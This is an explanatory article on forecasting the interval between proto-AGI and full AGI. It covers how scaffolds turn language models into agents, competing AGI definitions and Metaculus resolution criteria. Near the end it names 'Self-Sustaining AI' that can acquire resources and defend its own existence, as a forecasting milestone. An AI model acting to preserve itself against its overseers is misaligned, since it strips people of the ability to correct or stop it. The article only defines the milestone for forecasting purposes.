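# Forecasting the interval from proto-AGI to full AGI, and how language-model agents are judged against humans

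## How a language model becomes an agent, and what a forecast of AGI states

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that could do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Researchers disagree about its exact definition and about whether it will arrive all at once. Some forecasters expect an early, incomplete form, which they may call proto-AGI, weak AGI or minimal AGI, and the full form some time later. The usual candidate for the early form is a language model inside ordinary software that gives it tools, stores notes and calls it repeatedly until the task ends. This software is called a scaffold or harness, and the model and its scaffold together make up an agent.

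### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Strictly speaking, it is only a conditional probability model, as Xi, Chen and colleagues noted in *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023). A program produces a paragraph by picking one token according to those probabilities, appending it to the text and running the network again, repeating this a few hundred times.

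Developers build such a model in two phases. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters as it processes a huge amount of text, so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. Training maximises the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the text, where xₜ is the token at position t. The resulting model continues text well but is bad at answering questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later phase of training, gives the example of a model that is asked "What is the capital of France?" and replies with the same question about Germany, because it continues the pattern. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) shows the same behaviour by comparing two versions of a small model, Ministral 3. The pretrained version treats an instruction as a passage to complete, while the version with further training responds to it.

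That further training is called post-training. It usually begins with instruction tuning, which is still next-token prediction, but on examples that pair an instruction with a good response. Only the response counts towards the training signal. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model generates its own attempts, something scores them, and an algorithm changes the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

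The scorer can be a model that predicts human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Lazar (2024) describes it in *Frontier AI Ethics*, a person compares two answers to the same prompt, this model learns to predict such judgments, and developers use its predictions to tune the language model. The scorer can also be a program that checks whether an answer to a maths problem matches the known solution or whether software passes its tests. This method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, suits agents well because many of the tasks people give them end in something a program can check.

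The term "base model" has at least three meanings. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models for reasoning, reserves it for models that have had pretraining but no post-training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses it for whatever model an experiment starts from, and its list of base models includes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has already had instruction tuning. Forecasters often use it for the fully trained model without its scaffold. A statement such as "the base model cannot do this, but the agent can" is close to trivial under the first meaning but quite interesting under the third. "Underlying model" is a safer name for the third.

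### One bug fix, step by step

The underlying model takes one prompt, produces one output and stops. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) points out that it has no memory between calls and no loop, and that although it can output a request to use a tool, some other program has to carry the request out. (The same glossary reports that some people separate the scaffold, meaning the instructions and tool descriptions, from the harness, meaning the code that runs the loop. Makers of products such as Claude Code and Codex call the whole thing a harness, and for most purposes the two words are interchangeable.)

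*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop used by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model outputs a tool call, the scaffold executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again.

Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, built a teaching version small enough to follow in full. His agent, Ark, comes to 1,471 lines of Python, of which the loop takes up 18, and in his tests the model inside it was OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini. He gave it ten small maintenance jobs on a toy online shop. One was an off-by-one error in the code that divides the product catalogue into pages. The job starts with a test that fails and a description in the style of a bug report, which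 does not name the faulty file. Six of the ten runs followed the same basic sequence. For the pagination bug, that sequence looks like this:

| Step | Performed by | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scaffold | Copies the project into a temporary folder and builds a prompt from its standing instructions, the bug report and any notes on the project |
| 2 | Model | Outputs a line of reasoning and a request to list the files |
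| 3 | Scaffold | Checks the format of the request, lists the files, stores the result and builds a new prompt that includes it |
| 4 | Model | Outputs a request to read the file that handles the catalogue |
| 5 | Scaffold | Fetches the file and puts its text into the next prompt |
| 6 | Model | Outputs "finish" together with a patch, meaning the lines to remove and the lines to put in their place |
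| 7 | Scaffold | Validates the patch, corrects any wrong line counts, asks the user for approval, applies the change and runs the tests |

Ark fixed this bug in 18 seconds with six tool calls. The model only took in text and produced text. Another program parsed that output and changed the code on disk. The model also kept nothing between steps 2 and 4, so the list of files could influence its next output only because the scaffold had copied the list into the next prompt.

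This copying is limited by the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. Bolin explains that Codex handles this by replacing the long history with a shorter one that represents it. Ark resends only the last four steps and a brief summary of the files it has read, the searches it has made and whether it has run the tests.

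Agents differ in what ends the loop. Codex ends its turn when the model outputs a message with no tool call. Ark stops at the word "finish", or reports an error after a maximum number of rounds. SuperCoder, the coding agent that *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) studies, stops when there are no more tool calls, when it reaches a turn limit, or after 30 minutes. The people who wrote the scaffold or set up the test choose these limits, and a tight limit can cause a job that the model would otherwise have completed to be recorded as a failure.

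Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that most run a plain loop of this kind, while one, Agentless, runs a fixed sequence of scripts instead. The loop is not specific to programming. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) uses it to control robots, but limits the model to one tool call per turn because the consequences of physical actions are hard to predict.

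Ark solved eight of the ten jobs, and its score would have been higher if Valente had used only the tests that the agent could see. In one failed job, the agent had to make the shop reject orders that lacked a customer or products. Its patch passed every visible test but failed one that Valente had kept back, because the program raised the wrong type of error for a customer record without an identification number. Valente ran each job only once, and a model's output varies from run to run, so eight out of ten is a rough figure.

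The figure also measures Ark running gpt-5.4-mini, not gpt-5.4-mini alone. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states that evaluating an agent means evaluating "the harness and the model working together". Valente saw problems with both parts while building Ark. Two open-weight Qwen models that he tried early on often broke the required output format and wrote unreliable patches, so he switched to a commercial model. The scaffold also had faults. The model sometimes proposed edits to files whose contents had never appeared in its prompt, so he added an instruction to read a file before changing it. These are a developer's observations without before-and-after scores, so they give little indication of how much either change helped.

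The model and its scaffold are not always separate products. Hugging Face notes that developers may run many copies of the agent loop at a time during reinforcement learning and use the results to update the model's parameters. A model trained in one scaffold may do worse in another, and in that case even the underlying model's ability depends partly on the scaffold it was trained in.

### What a timeline forecast states

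The events in AGI forecasts are much harder to identify than the end of a bug fix, when the tests either pass or fail. For example, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a milestone called the "Automated Coder" in its model of AI progress. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as an AI so valuable for coding that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than do without AI. This definition is fairly precise, but a company is unlikely ever to face that choice in public, so an outsider would struggle to name the day the milestone was reached.

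Question writers deal with this by adding resolution criteria, the written conditions for declaring a forecasting question answered. These might name a particular test, a passing score, a judge and a deadline. The criteria may not match the event that people care about, because a system might pass the test without having the ability, or have the ability but never be tested.

A forecast of an event is a probability distribution over the dates on which it might happen. For each date t, the forecast gives the probability F(t) = P(T ≤ t) that the event will have happened by then, where T is the date on which it happens. A forecaster might give 10% by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2034 and 90% by the end of 2070. The median is the date at which F reaches 50%, here the end of 2034. Readers can easily confuse it with the mode, which is the single most likely date. AGI forecasts tend to have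 a long tail of late dates, which makes the median later than the mode, so the forecaster in this example could well think 2030 is the most likely year.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrects press reports that confused the authors' modes with their medians, and so misstated how far their views had moved since their 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. The authors concede that they had not displayed the relevant numbers very prominently. Several newspapers also attributed the default forecast on the group's website to one author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when it came from the parameter settings of another, Eli Lifland.

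The same post distinguishes a mathematical model's output from an "all-things-considered" forecast, in which forecasters adjust that output for whatever they think the model leaves out. They can calculate the model's date by setting every parameter to its median value, or by drawing the parameters at random many times and taking the median of the resulting dates. AI Futures Project warns that the two methods sometimes give significantly different dates.

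Many forecasts are also conditional, and leaving out the condition can shift the headline date by decades. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that AGI arrives this century. Her forecast gives two median dates. Her median conditional on arrival this century is the date by which she thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI has arrived, since 30% is half of 60%. Her unconditional median is the date by which she thinks that chance is 50%, which may be much later.

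The median interval between proto-AGI and full AGI can differ from the gap between their median dates. For example, there might be three equally likely futures, in which the two stages arrive in 2028 and 2036, in 2030 and 2031, and in 2034 and 2035. The median dates are 2030 and 2035, five years apart, but the intervals are eight years, one year and one year, so the median interval is one year. (The average interval, a little over three years, does equal the difference between the average dates.) Forecasting the interval therefore requires an estimate of how the two dates are related, which a pair of separate medians does not provide.

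To use a two-stage forecast, a reader needs to know where the thresholds lie, whether the score measures the model's ability or the agent's, and how long the interval between the thresholds is. People usually want the interval, but it means little without the other two answers. Two people who expect exactly the same technology in every future year will still report different intervals if one of them puts the lower threshold at a system that the other regards as an ordinary chatbot. The difference between model and agent matters because, if a better scaffold can get an existing model over the lower threshold, the interval may start when somebody writes that scaffold, perhaps long after the model finished training.

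## How proto-AGI and full AGI are defined

There is no agreed test for proto-AGI. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel used the term for early research systems that combined several abilities in one design, and in 2018 he published an article surveying a "proto-AGI landscape" of them. People have since extended the term to language-model agents that can do many kinds of task but still fail at some that most people find easy. Goertzel's systems were called proto-AGI because of their design and what their builders hoped they would become, while agents are called that because of the range of things they can already do. Nobody has settled how wide that range has to be, so a forecast that proto-AGI will arrive in 2027 is incomplete until the forecaster describes a system that would count as proto-AGI.

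"AGI" has a similar history. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, tells the story in a podcast interview, Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). Goertzel was planning a book about machines that could learn, reason, write poetry and do maths, at a time when a typical AI program just played poker or turned text into speech. Legg suggested putting the word "general" in the name. He had a field of research in mind, but people online soon began asking when AGI would arrive, and that question needs a definition of the machine, which nobody had supplied. (Legg and Goertzel learned years later that Mark Gubrud had used the term in a 1997 paper. Gubrud meant systems that rival the brain in complexity and speed and can replace human intelligence in practically any industrial or military operation.)

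### Legg's two thresholds

Legg now uses two thresholds for AGI. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do at least the cognitive tasks people can typically do. He prefers this bar because a system that met only a lower one would still fail at things we expect of anyone, while a higher one would exclude many people. Full AGI can do everything human cognition can achieve, including rare feats such as developing a new theory in physics or composing a great symphony. Superintelligence, the level beyond full AGI, is as general as AGI but far more capable than any human. Legg has tried several times to define superintelligence precisely and has found a significant problem with every attempt.

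In December 2025 he thought that existing systems were still below the lower threshold, though only by a few years. They could speak around 150 languages, and they knew things about the suburb in New Zealand where he grew up. But they were bad at learning a job over an extended period, as a new employee does. They also struggled to tell which of two cars in a picture was really the bigger one when one stood further away, or to count the lines meeting at a point in a diagram. (His best guess, as The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports it, is about two years to minimal AGI and another three to six to full AGI.)

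Legg's proposed test for minimal AGI has two phases. Testers first assemble a large suite of cognitive tasks, possibly thousands, for which they know typical human performance. A system that fails any of them is not a minimal AGI. If it passes them all, a team of people gets a month or two to find another cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. They may look inside the system and use any other method they like. If they find no such task, Legg would accept that the system is a minimal AGI for most practical purposes.

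Legg's test is much more concrete than a one-line definition, and its second phase makes it hard for a company to pass by training on the test. But disqualifying a system for a single failure is very strict. If "typical performance" means the median, half of all people fall short on any single task, and practically nobody would reach it on every one of several thousand, so the typical person would fail a literal version of the test. Legg could fix this by tolerating a few failures, but someone would then have to choose how many.

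The test also covers only the lower threshold. Legg's definition of full AGI gives examples of what it could do, but no procedure for deciding whether a system can do all of it. A two-stage forecast using his definitions therefore has a fairly well-specified start but a vague end.

### Google DeepMind's levels

Legg also co-wrote a more detailed scheme with Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and others, *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, first written in 2023. They reviewed nine existing definitions and concluded that a good one needs to cover both performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, meaning how many kinds of task it does that well. A system can be strong in one and weak in the other. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, gives the examples of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow,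 and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

Morris and colleagues arrange the two quantities in a grid, with these examples:

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing online piecework, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
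| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Imagen | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

From level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer only to people who have the skill in question. To reach level 2 in English writing, for example, a system has to match the median person who is literate and fluent in English. A Competent AGI has to reach that standard on most cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. It can be well above the standard on some tasks and below it on others. The language models of 2023 were already Competent at short essays and simple coding, but Morris and colleagues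 judged them only Emerging at most tasks, including maths and factual accuracy, and so rated them Emerging AGI overall.

"Levels of AGI" describes Competent AGI as the closest match for several older definitions, including Legg's, though it differs slightly from his minimal AGI. A system that is as good as the median lawyer, programmer or translator but can't reliably count the lines in a diagram would fail Legg's test. It could still qualify as a Competent AGI, because that level requires competence at most tasks, not all. Another system might do everything an ordinary person can do and still write worse software than the median programmer. If it also fell short of skilled people in enough other fields, it would pass Legg's test but miss the Competent level.

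The grid also shows how much definitions of AGI differ. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGI because of their generality. Morris and colleagues place that definition at level 1 and OpenAI's, which concerns outperforming people at work, nearer level 4. Someone who treats Emerging AGI as proto-AGI and Exceptional AGI as full AGI has to start the interval no later than 2023.

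Unlike Legg, Morris and colleagues don't provide a test for their levels. They want a benchmark of varied, realistic tasks that testers keep adding to, but they leave open what share of the tasks a system must pass at each level. They think the share will be very high, though probably below 100%, because individual people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. Until someone picks the tasks and the share, two careful judges could give the same system different levels.

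Autonomy has a separate six-level scale. At level 0, people do everything themselves. At levels 1 to 5, the AI is, in order, a tool, a consultant that people call on when they want it, a collaborator on equal terms, an expert that leads the work with a person's guidance, and a fully autonomous agent. Morris and colleagues separate autonomy from capability because greater capability makes more autonomy possible without making it desirable. For example, a company could build an AGI and let people use it only as a consultant.

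This sense of "agent" is much more demanding than the usual one. The paper expects the top autonomy level to suit only Exceptional AGI or superintelligence, and its table lists no system that had reached it. A coding agent such as Ark, which starts work when given a job and waits for approval before changing a file, looks more like a "consultant". So putting a model in a scaffold makes it an agent in the ordinary sense but tells us little about where it falls on either scale.

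### OpenAI's charter and its five stages

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because this definition includes autonomy, a model that could do most jobs well but needed a person to direct each step would presumably not qualify, whatever its level on Google DeepMind's grid.

Morris and colleagues like the focus on what a system can do and see economic value as a possible yardstick, but they have two main objections. Some abilities we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, have no clear economic value. And a system produces economic value only when somebody deploys it, which law, ethics or public opinion may delay for years after the system becomes capable. They would rather count the ability to replace labour than the replacement itself. This difference matters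 a lot to forecasters, because if the definition requires deployment, slow regulation can delay the date of AGI.

The charter also does not specify which humans the systems must outperform or whether physical work counts, though such work is a large part of the economy. Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI did not mean to include robotics, since it closed its robotics research division in 2021. That is a reasonable guess, but the wording allows either reading. Toner quotes a second OpenAI definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which omits both autonomy and economic value. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered a threshold of $100 billion in profit, but reject it because narrow technologies like the iPhone can also earn billions.

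OpenAI has a five-stage scale as well, which Bloomberg reported in July 2024. The stages are:

1. chatbots, which hold a conversation
2. reasoners, which solve problems at a human level
3. agents, which take actions
4. innovators, which help with invention
5. organisations, which do the work of a whole organisation

This is probably the best-known scheme that makes agents a stage on the way to AGI. It lists roles but doesn't specify a task set, pass mark or human percentile. Even a fairly weak model can take actions once it has a scaffold. If the agent also has to be reliable, a forecaster needs to specify how reliable and at which tasks.

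### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues took a more quantitative approach. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they measure this using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities. Researchers built the theory by giving people many different tests and finding which scores tend to rise and fall together. Kevin McGrew, one of the psychologists who developed it, is a co-author of the paper.

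They split general intelligence into ten abilities worth 10 percentage points each. The AGI score is the sum of the ten, and 100% means AGI. These are the scores they gave to GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025):

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to proofreading long documents | 6 | 10 |
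| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information during a task | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly and without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
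| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple cognitive tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The points come from narrower tests. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, has two points for deduction, four for induction, two for understanding other people's beliefs, one for planning and one for adapting when a rule changes. The induction test uses Raven's matrices, puzzles that require finding the pattern in a grid of shapes. Two points are for puzzles described in words and two for puzzles shown as pictures. In each format, a system gets no points if it does worse than the median person, one point from the 50th percentile and two from the 90th. The adaptation test is a card-sorting game in which the sorting rule changes without warning. GPT-5 earned two of the four induction points and did not earn the adaptation point.

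The "well-educated adult" is a demanding standard. A system must match the typical well-educated adult at naming round objects for a minute, but it needs to reach the 90th percentile for full marks on Raven's matrices. In physics, chemistry and other school subjects, the sufficient mark is the top grade in an American Advanced Placement exam, which often corresponds to about the 80th percentile of the students who take it. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% describes someone highly proficient across all the tests, and that a college degree is not enough. Few real adults would score that high. Their threshold is therefore above Legg's minimal AGI in many areas, but well below his full AGI, because it does not require a system to invent a new theory of physics.

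Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally because they did not know which ones matter most in an AI. People who do well at on-the-spot reasoning tend to do well at other cognitive tasks, but that may not be true of AI systems. Other weights would be defensible and would give other totals. Leaving out vision, hearing and speed and rescaling the other seven abilities raises GPT-5 from 57% to 63% and GPT-4 from 27% to 34%. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would put both models at zero. Because the scores are added, a system could reach 90% with nothing for long-term memory storage, though Hendrycks and colleagues say it would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the score for each ability as well as the total.

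GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, but none of the gain came from memory storage, retrieval or speed, so the rise in the total is little help in predicting when a model will learn and remember over weeks. There is also no official series of scores to extrapolate from, because Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on the definition's web page in August 2026. Anyone can use the tasks to grade newer models, but some of the grading takes judgment, so two graders may reach different scores.

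### The same four questions for each scheme

These schemes differ mainly in which people set the standard, how many tasks count, whether they include physical work, and what help a system may have.

| Scheme | Typical or expert human? | Most or all tasks? | Physical work? | Tools and scaffolds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg's minimal AGI | Typical people | All cognitive tasks that people can typically do | No | Not specified |
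| Legg's full AGI | The most exceptional people | Everything human cognition can achieve | No | Not specified |
| Levels of AGI, at Competent | The median adult with the relevant skill | Most, with the exact share left open | Not required | No rule for the AI; undecided for the people in the comparison |
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans", with no further detail | Most economically valuable work | Not specified | Not specified |
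| OpenAI's five stages | Human level at the second stage, otherwise not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified, though the third stage requires taking actions |
| *A Definition of AGI* | A highly proficient, well-educated adult | All ten abilities | No | Off in some tests, on in one, otherwise mostly not specified |

The definitions come closest to agreement on physical work, which most of them do not require. *A Definition of AGI* still involves the senses, and one of its speed tests has the system move a mouse pointer. But *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities in a fuller version of the psychological theory, including smell, touch and bodily movement, and notes that Hendrycks and colleagues excluded six physical or sensory ones.

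The schemes give much less guidance on tools and scaffolds. Only Hendrycks and colleagues give explicit rules for the system under test. They switch off external tools for common sense, arithmetic, text-based working memory, long-term memory storage and the test for made-up facts, and switch on search for current affairs. Most of the other tests have no such rule. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of settling claims about AGI, criticises the definition for not stating whether performance that depends on prompting is enough. It also points out that whoever adapts the human tests to machines has to decide how to treat memory.

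Memory scores can depend on this discretion. In the storage tests, an AI is given new information, such as a short story or the names of several faces, and has to recall it in a new session after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. A scaffold can save notes to a file and put them in a later prompt. The rules forbid external tools, with internet search as the example, so graders could disagree about whether the file is allowed. A strict grader would remove it and probably give a zero, while a lenient one might treat it as part of the system and award the same model some of the ten points. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably side with the strict grader, since they think long prompts and search cover up missing abilities.

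Morris and colleagues seem to take the opposite view. They want to judge capabilities rather than the process behind them, so it shouldn't matter whether a correct answer owes more to the model or to its scaffold. This is only an inference, because they don't apply the principle to scaffolds. They do recognise a related problem with the image generator DALL-E 2. They rated it Expert for the quality of its pictures but thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most people could not write prompts that brought out its best work.

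Morris and colleagues leave open whether the humans compared with an AI system may use tools. They give the example of a self-driving car. Comparing it with a driver who has no modern safety technology would not be very informative, because the realistic alternative is a driver who has some. If the same reasoning applies to office work, the humans in the comparison can use AI assistants, and the threshold for AGI rises whenever those assistants improve.

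### Whether the term is too vague to forecast

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2026 that people should stop using the term "AGI", which she calls a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The vagueness was harmless when AGI was far off and the best AI systems could each do one thing, such as read zip codes or filter spam, because the term still gave a clear enough sense of direction. It would have stayed harmless if AI had advanced evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, because a system would then have met all the definitions at about the same time. But abilities have advanced unevenly. The best systems now meet some definitions and fall far short of others, and they may meet the rest at widely separated times.

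Toner reports that serious people claimed AGI had arrived in April 2025, in December 2025 and again in February 2026, while others still thought it was at least a decade away. In the Google DeepMind interview, Legg says people give him timelines of three years or twenty, and he sometimes finds that he agrees with them about what will happen and that they only mean something else by the word. Definitions differ even within one company. Toner's list includes Google DeepMind's "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", which is near Legg's lower threshold, and a definition from its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, that requires all human cognitive capabilities, which is near Legg's upper one.

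Some of this disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same test results, because people use different criteria for AGI. Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI came with language, because the set of things you could ask a language model to do became open-ended. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told him that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet or use enormous computing power for a simple query. Agüera y Arcas's criterion is the range of tasks a system can do, and Bach's is how much data and computation it needs to do them.

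Toner's objection is convincing against forecasts that use the word "AGI" without defining it. It is weaker against forecasts of Legg's minimal AGI or of a score on a fixed version of the ten-ability test, because those forecasters have said what would count. The remaining problem is that readers and headline writers tend to repeat the date without the definition.

She recommends naming the milestone one expects to change things and explaining why. Her examples are fully automated AI research, which could make progress much faster; AI as adaptable as humans, which could cause massive and permanent job losses; AI that no longer needs people for its energy or chips; and AI that deserves moral consideration. Hendrycks and colleagues define similar milestones: "Recursive AI" can carry out all AI research without human input; "Self-Sustaining AI" can acquire resources and defend its own existence;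 and "Replacement AI" does almost every task, including physical ones, more effectively and cheaply than people.

"Transformative AI", a popular alternative to "AGI", is not necessarily clearer. It usually means AI that brings about a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Suppose the AI of 2025 would have led to such a change within ten years even if progress had stopped, and the AI of 2026 would do so within one. The later systems would then bring about the change, although the earlier ones were already capable of it, and it isn't obvious which should count as transformative. The date would also depend on how quickly businesses and governments adopt the technology. A milestone is easier to forecast if it depends only on what a system can do, and more useful if it comes early enough for people to act on it. AI that does every job better and more cheaply than human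 workers is a clear enough milestone, but most of what people worry about would probably happen before then.

Named milestones also make it harder to assume two stages in a fixed order. Hendrycks and colleagues note that some of their types could come before or after AGI. For example, an AI might run AI research on its own before it can tell which car in a photograph is bigger. Automated research, the more consequential event, would then come before Legg's lower threshold. Forecasters who use milestones must therefore estimate their order as well as the time between them. The forecasting platform Metaculus instead keeps the word "AGI" and defines it by a list of tests.

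## How forecasting questions test for the two stages

Anyone can enter a forecast on Metaculus, which combines the forecasts into a community prediction that gives recent ones more weight. Two of its questions together form a two-stage forecast of AGI. People often call *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) the weak question and *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) the strong question. Between 1,800 and 1,900 people have entered forecasts on each.

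### Four criteria for each stage

To count for either question, one system has to meet all four criteria in that question's column:

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human standard | A typical college-educated person could easily do all four | At least some people could do all four |
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes images and audio files as well as text |
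| Language and knowledge | Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | Average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions by Dan Hendrycks and others |
| Problem solving | Reach the 75th percentile of human students (a score of 600 in 2016) on a full SAT maths section, working from images of the pages | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark, with one attempt at each |
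| Action | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people |

In a Turing test, judges talk to a hidden person and a hidden program and try to tell which is which. In the adversarial version, the judges deliberately ask difficult questions that favour the person. The Winograd challenge tests common sense with ambiguous pronouns. For example, in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader has to know that "it" means the trophy. *Montezuma's Revenge* is an old platform game that is hard for learning algorithms because a player who presses buttons at random almost never scores.

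Metaculus has changed the wording of both questions. A user called Anthony (2020) wrote the weak question, which began as *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?* The tests that now define the early stage therefore originally defined AGI itself. The first version also ruled out any system with ten or more SAT exams in its training data. Metaculus later dropped this limit, which a model trained on much of the internet could hardly have met. The strong question has become slightly easier. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a copy of it on a play-money prediction market, has an older version that requires at least 75% in every exam subject as well as a 90% average. A March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* requires only the average.

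The strong criteria don't include the weak ones, so a system could hold the two-hour conversation, pass the exams, write the programs and build the car without anyone having tested it on an Atari game. The strong question would then resolve first, and the interval would be negative. This is unlikely, but it is possible because the two questions use different sets of tests rather than a lower and a higher threshold on the same tests.

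### Whether a scaffolded agent is a single system

Both questions require a "single unified software system". Using a scaffold doesn't disqualify an entrant, because the requirement is for a system rather than a model. The system must be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question, or report its progress and name the objects it sees during the game or the car assembly. This is meant to exclude anything "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks like the above".

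Suppose a company enters an agent built on one language model, with tools for viewing a screen, pressing keys, running code and saving notes. The agent reads the SAT pages as images and works out the answers. It plays *Montezuma's Revenge* by looking at the screen and choosing which key to press. This agent should qualify because the same model does both tasks and its tools aren't specialized for either; they would be just as useful for other tasks, such as booking a train.

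A different company's agent also has a language model at the front, but when the model recognises *Montezuma's Revenge*, it launches a separate neural network trained only to play that game. When it recognises an SAT paper, it launches a program built for SAT papers. This agent might manage the examples in the unity rule, because the language model could read the game-playing network's log and report to the judges which room it had reached. But the rule is meant to exclude this kind of assembly. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) also describes the rule as excluding "four different ad hoc AIs cobbled together".

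So a model may have separate tools for games and exams, as long as the tools don't do the playing and the maths for it. Many real agents would fall in between. A scaffold might include advice about keys and ladders and a tool that maps this one game from screenshots. The model still chooses every move, but a programmer has done part of the exploring. A tool that read the player's position from the game's memory would be a clearer violation, since the criterion allows only visual input. The model might also write its own game-playing program during the test, which seems to be within the spirit of the question because the general system itself can write the program.

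People have to settle these cases because the wording doesn't. If forecasters dispute whether a system meets the weak criteria, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing decide by majority vote. A similar committee can resolve the strong question, as can a direct demonstration or a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system can meet the criteria. A company could therefore resolve the strong question without publicly showing its system building a model car, provided that people believed its statement.

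### Which criteria are still hard

Current systems almost certainly meet the SAT criterion. Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult maths problems, had reached 94% by September 2026. Scoring 600 on a school-leaver's exam is much easier. Current systems can probably also meet the Winograd criterion and answer the exam questions in the strong question. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 almost full marks for general knowledge, reading and writing.

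*Montezuma's Revenge* is a more plausible obstacle to resolving the weak question. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader cited the game and the "unified system" rule as the reasons for betting against. Part of the difficulty may be finding someone to run the test. A company has little commercial reason to show that its flagship model can explore all 24 rooms of an Atari game, and even less to do it with the same system that takes the SAT and the Turing test. The question would stay open even if different systems met all four criteria between them.

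It is hard to judge from a model's other results whether it would pass the Turing tests. A model with expert knowledge of every subject has to hide most of it, because no human contestant knows that much. Developers also tend to train their assistants to say that they are AI. Passing may therefore require some deliberate preparation. The two-hour version also gives hostile judges plenty of time to find a mistake.

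The programming criterion looked difficult when GPT-4o was current but looks much less difficult now. Todd notes that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a harder set of programming problems, reached 53% by the end of 2025. He had forecast 23% for the end of 2026.

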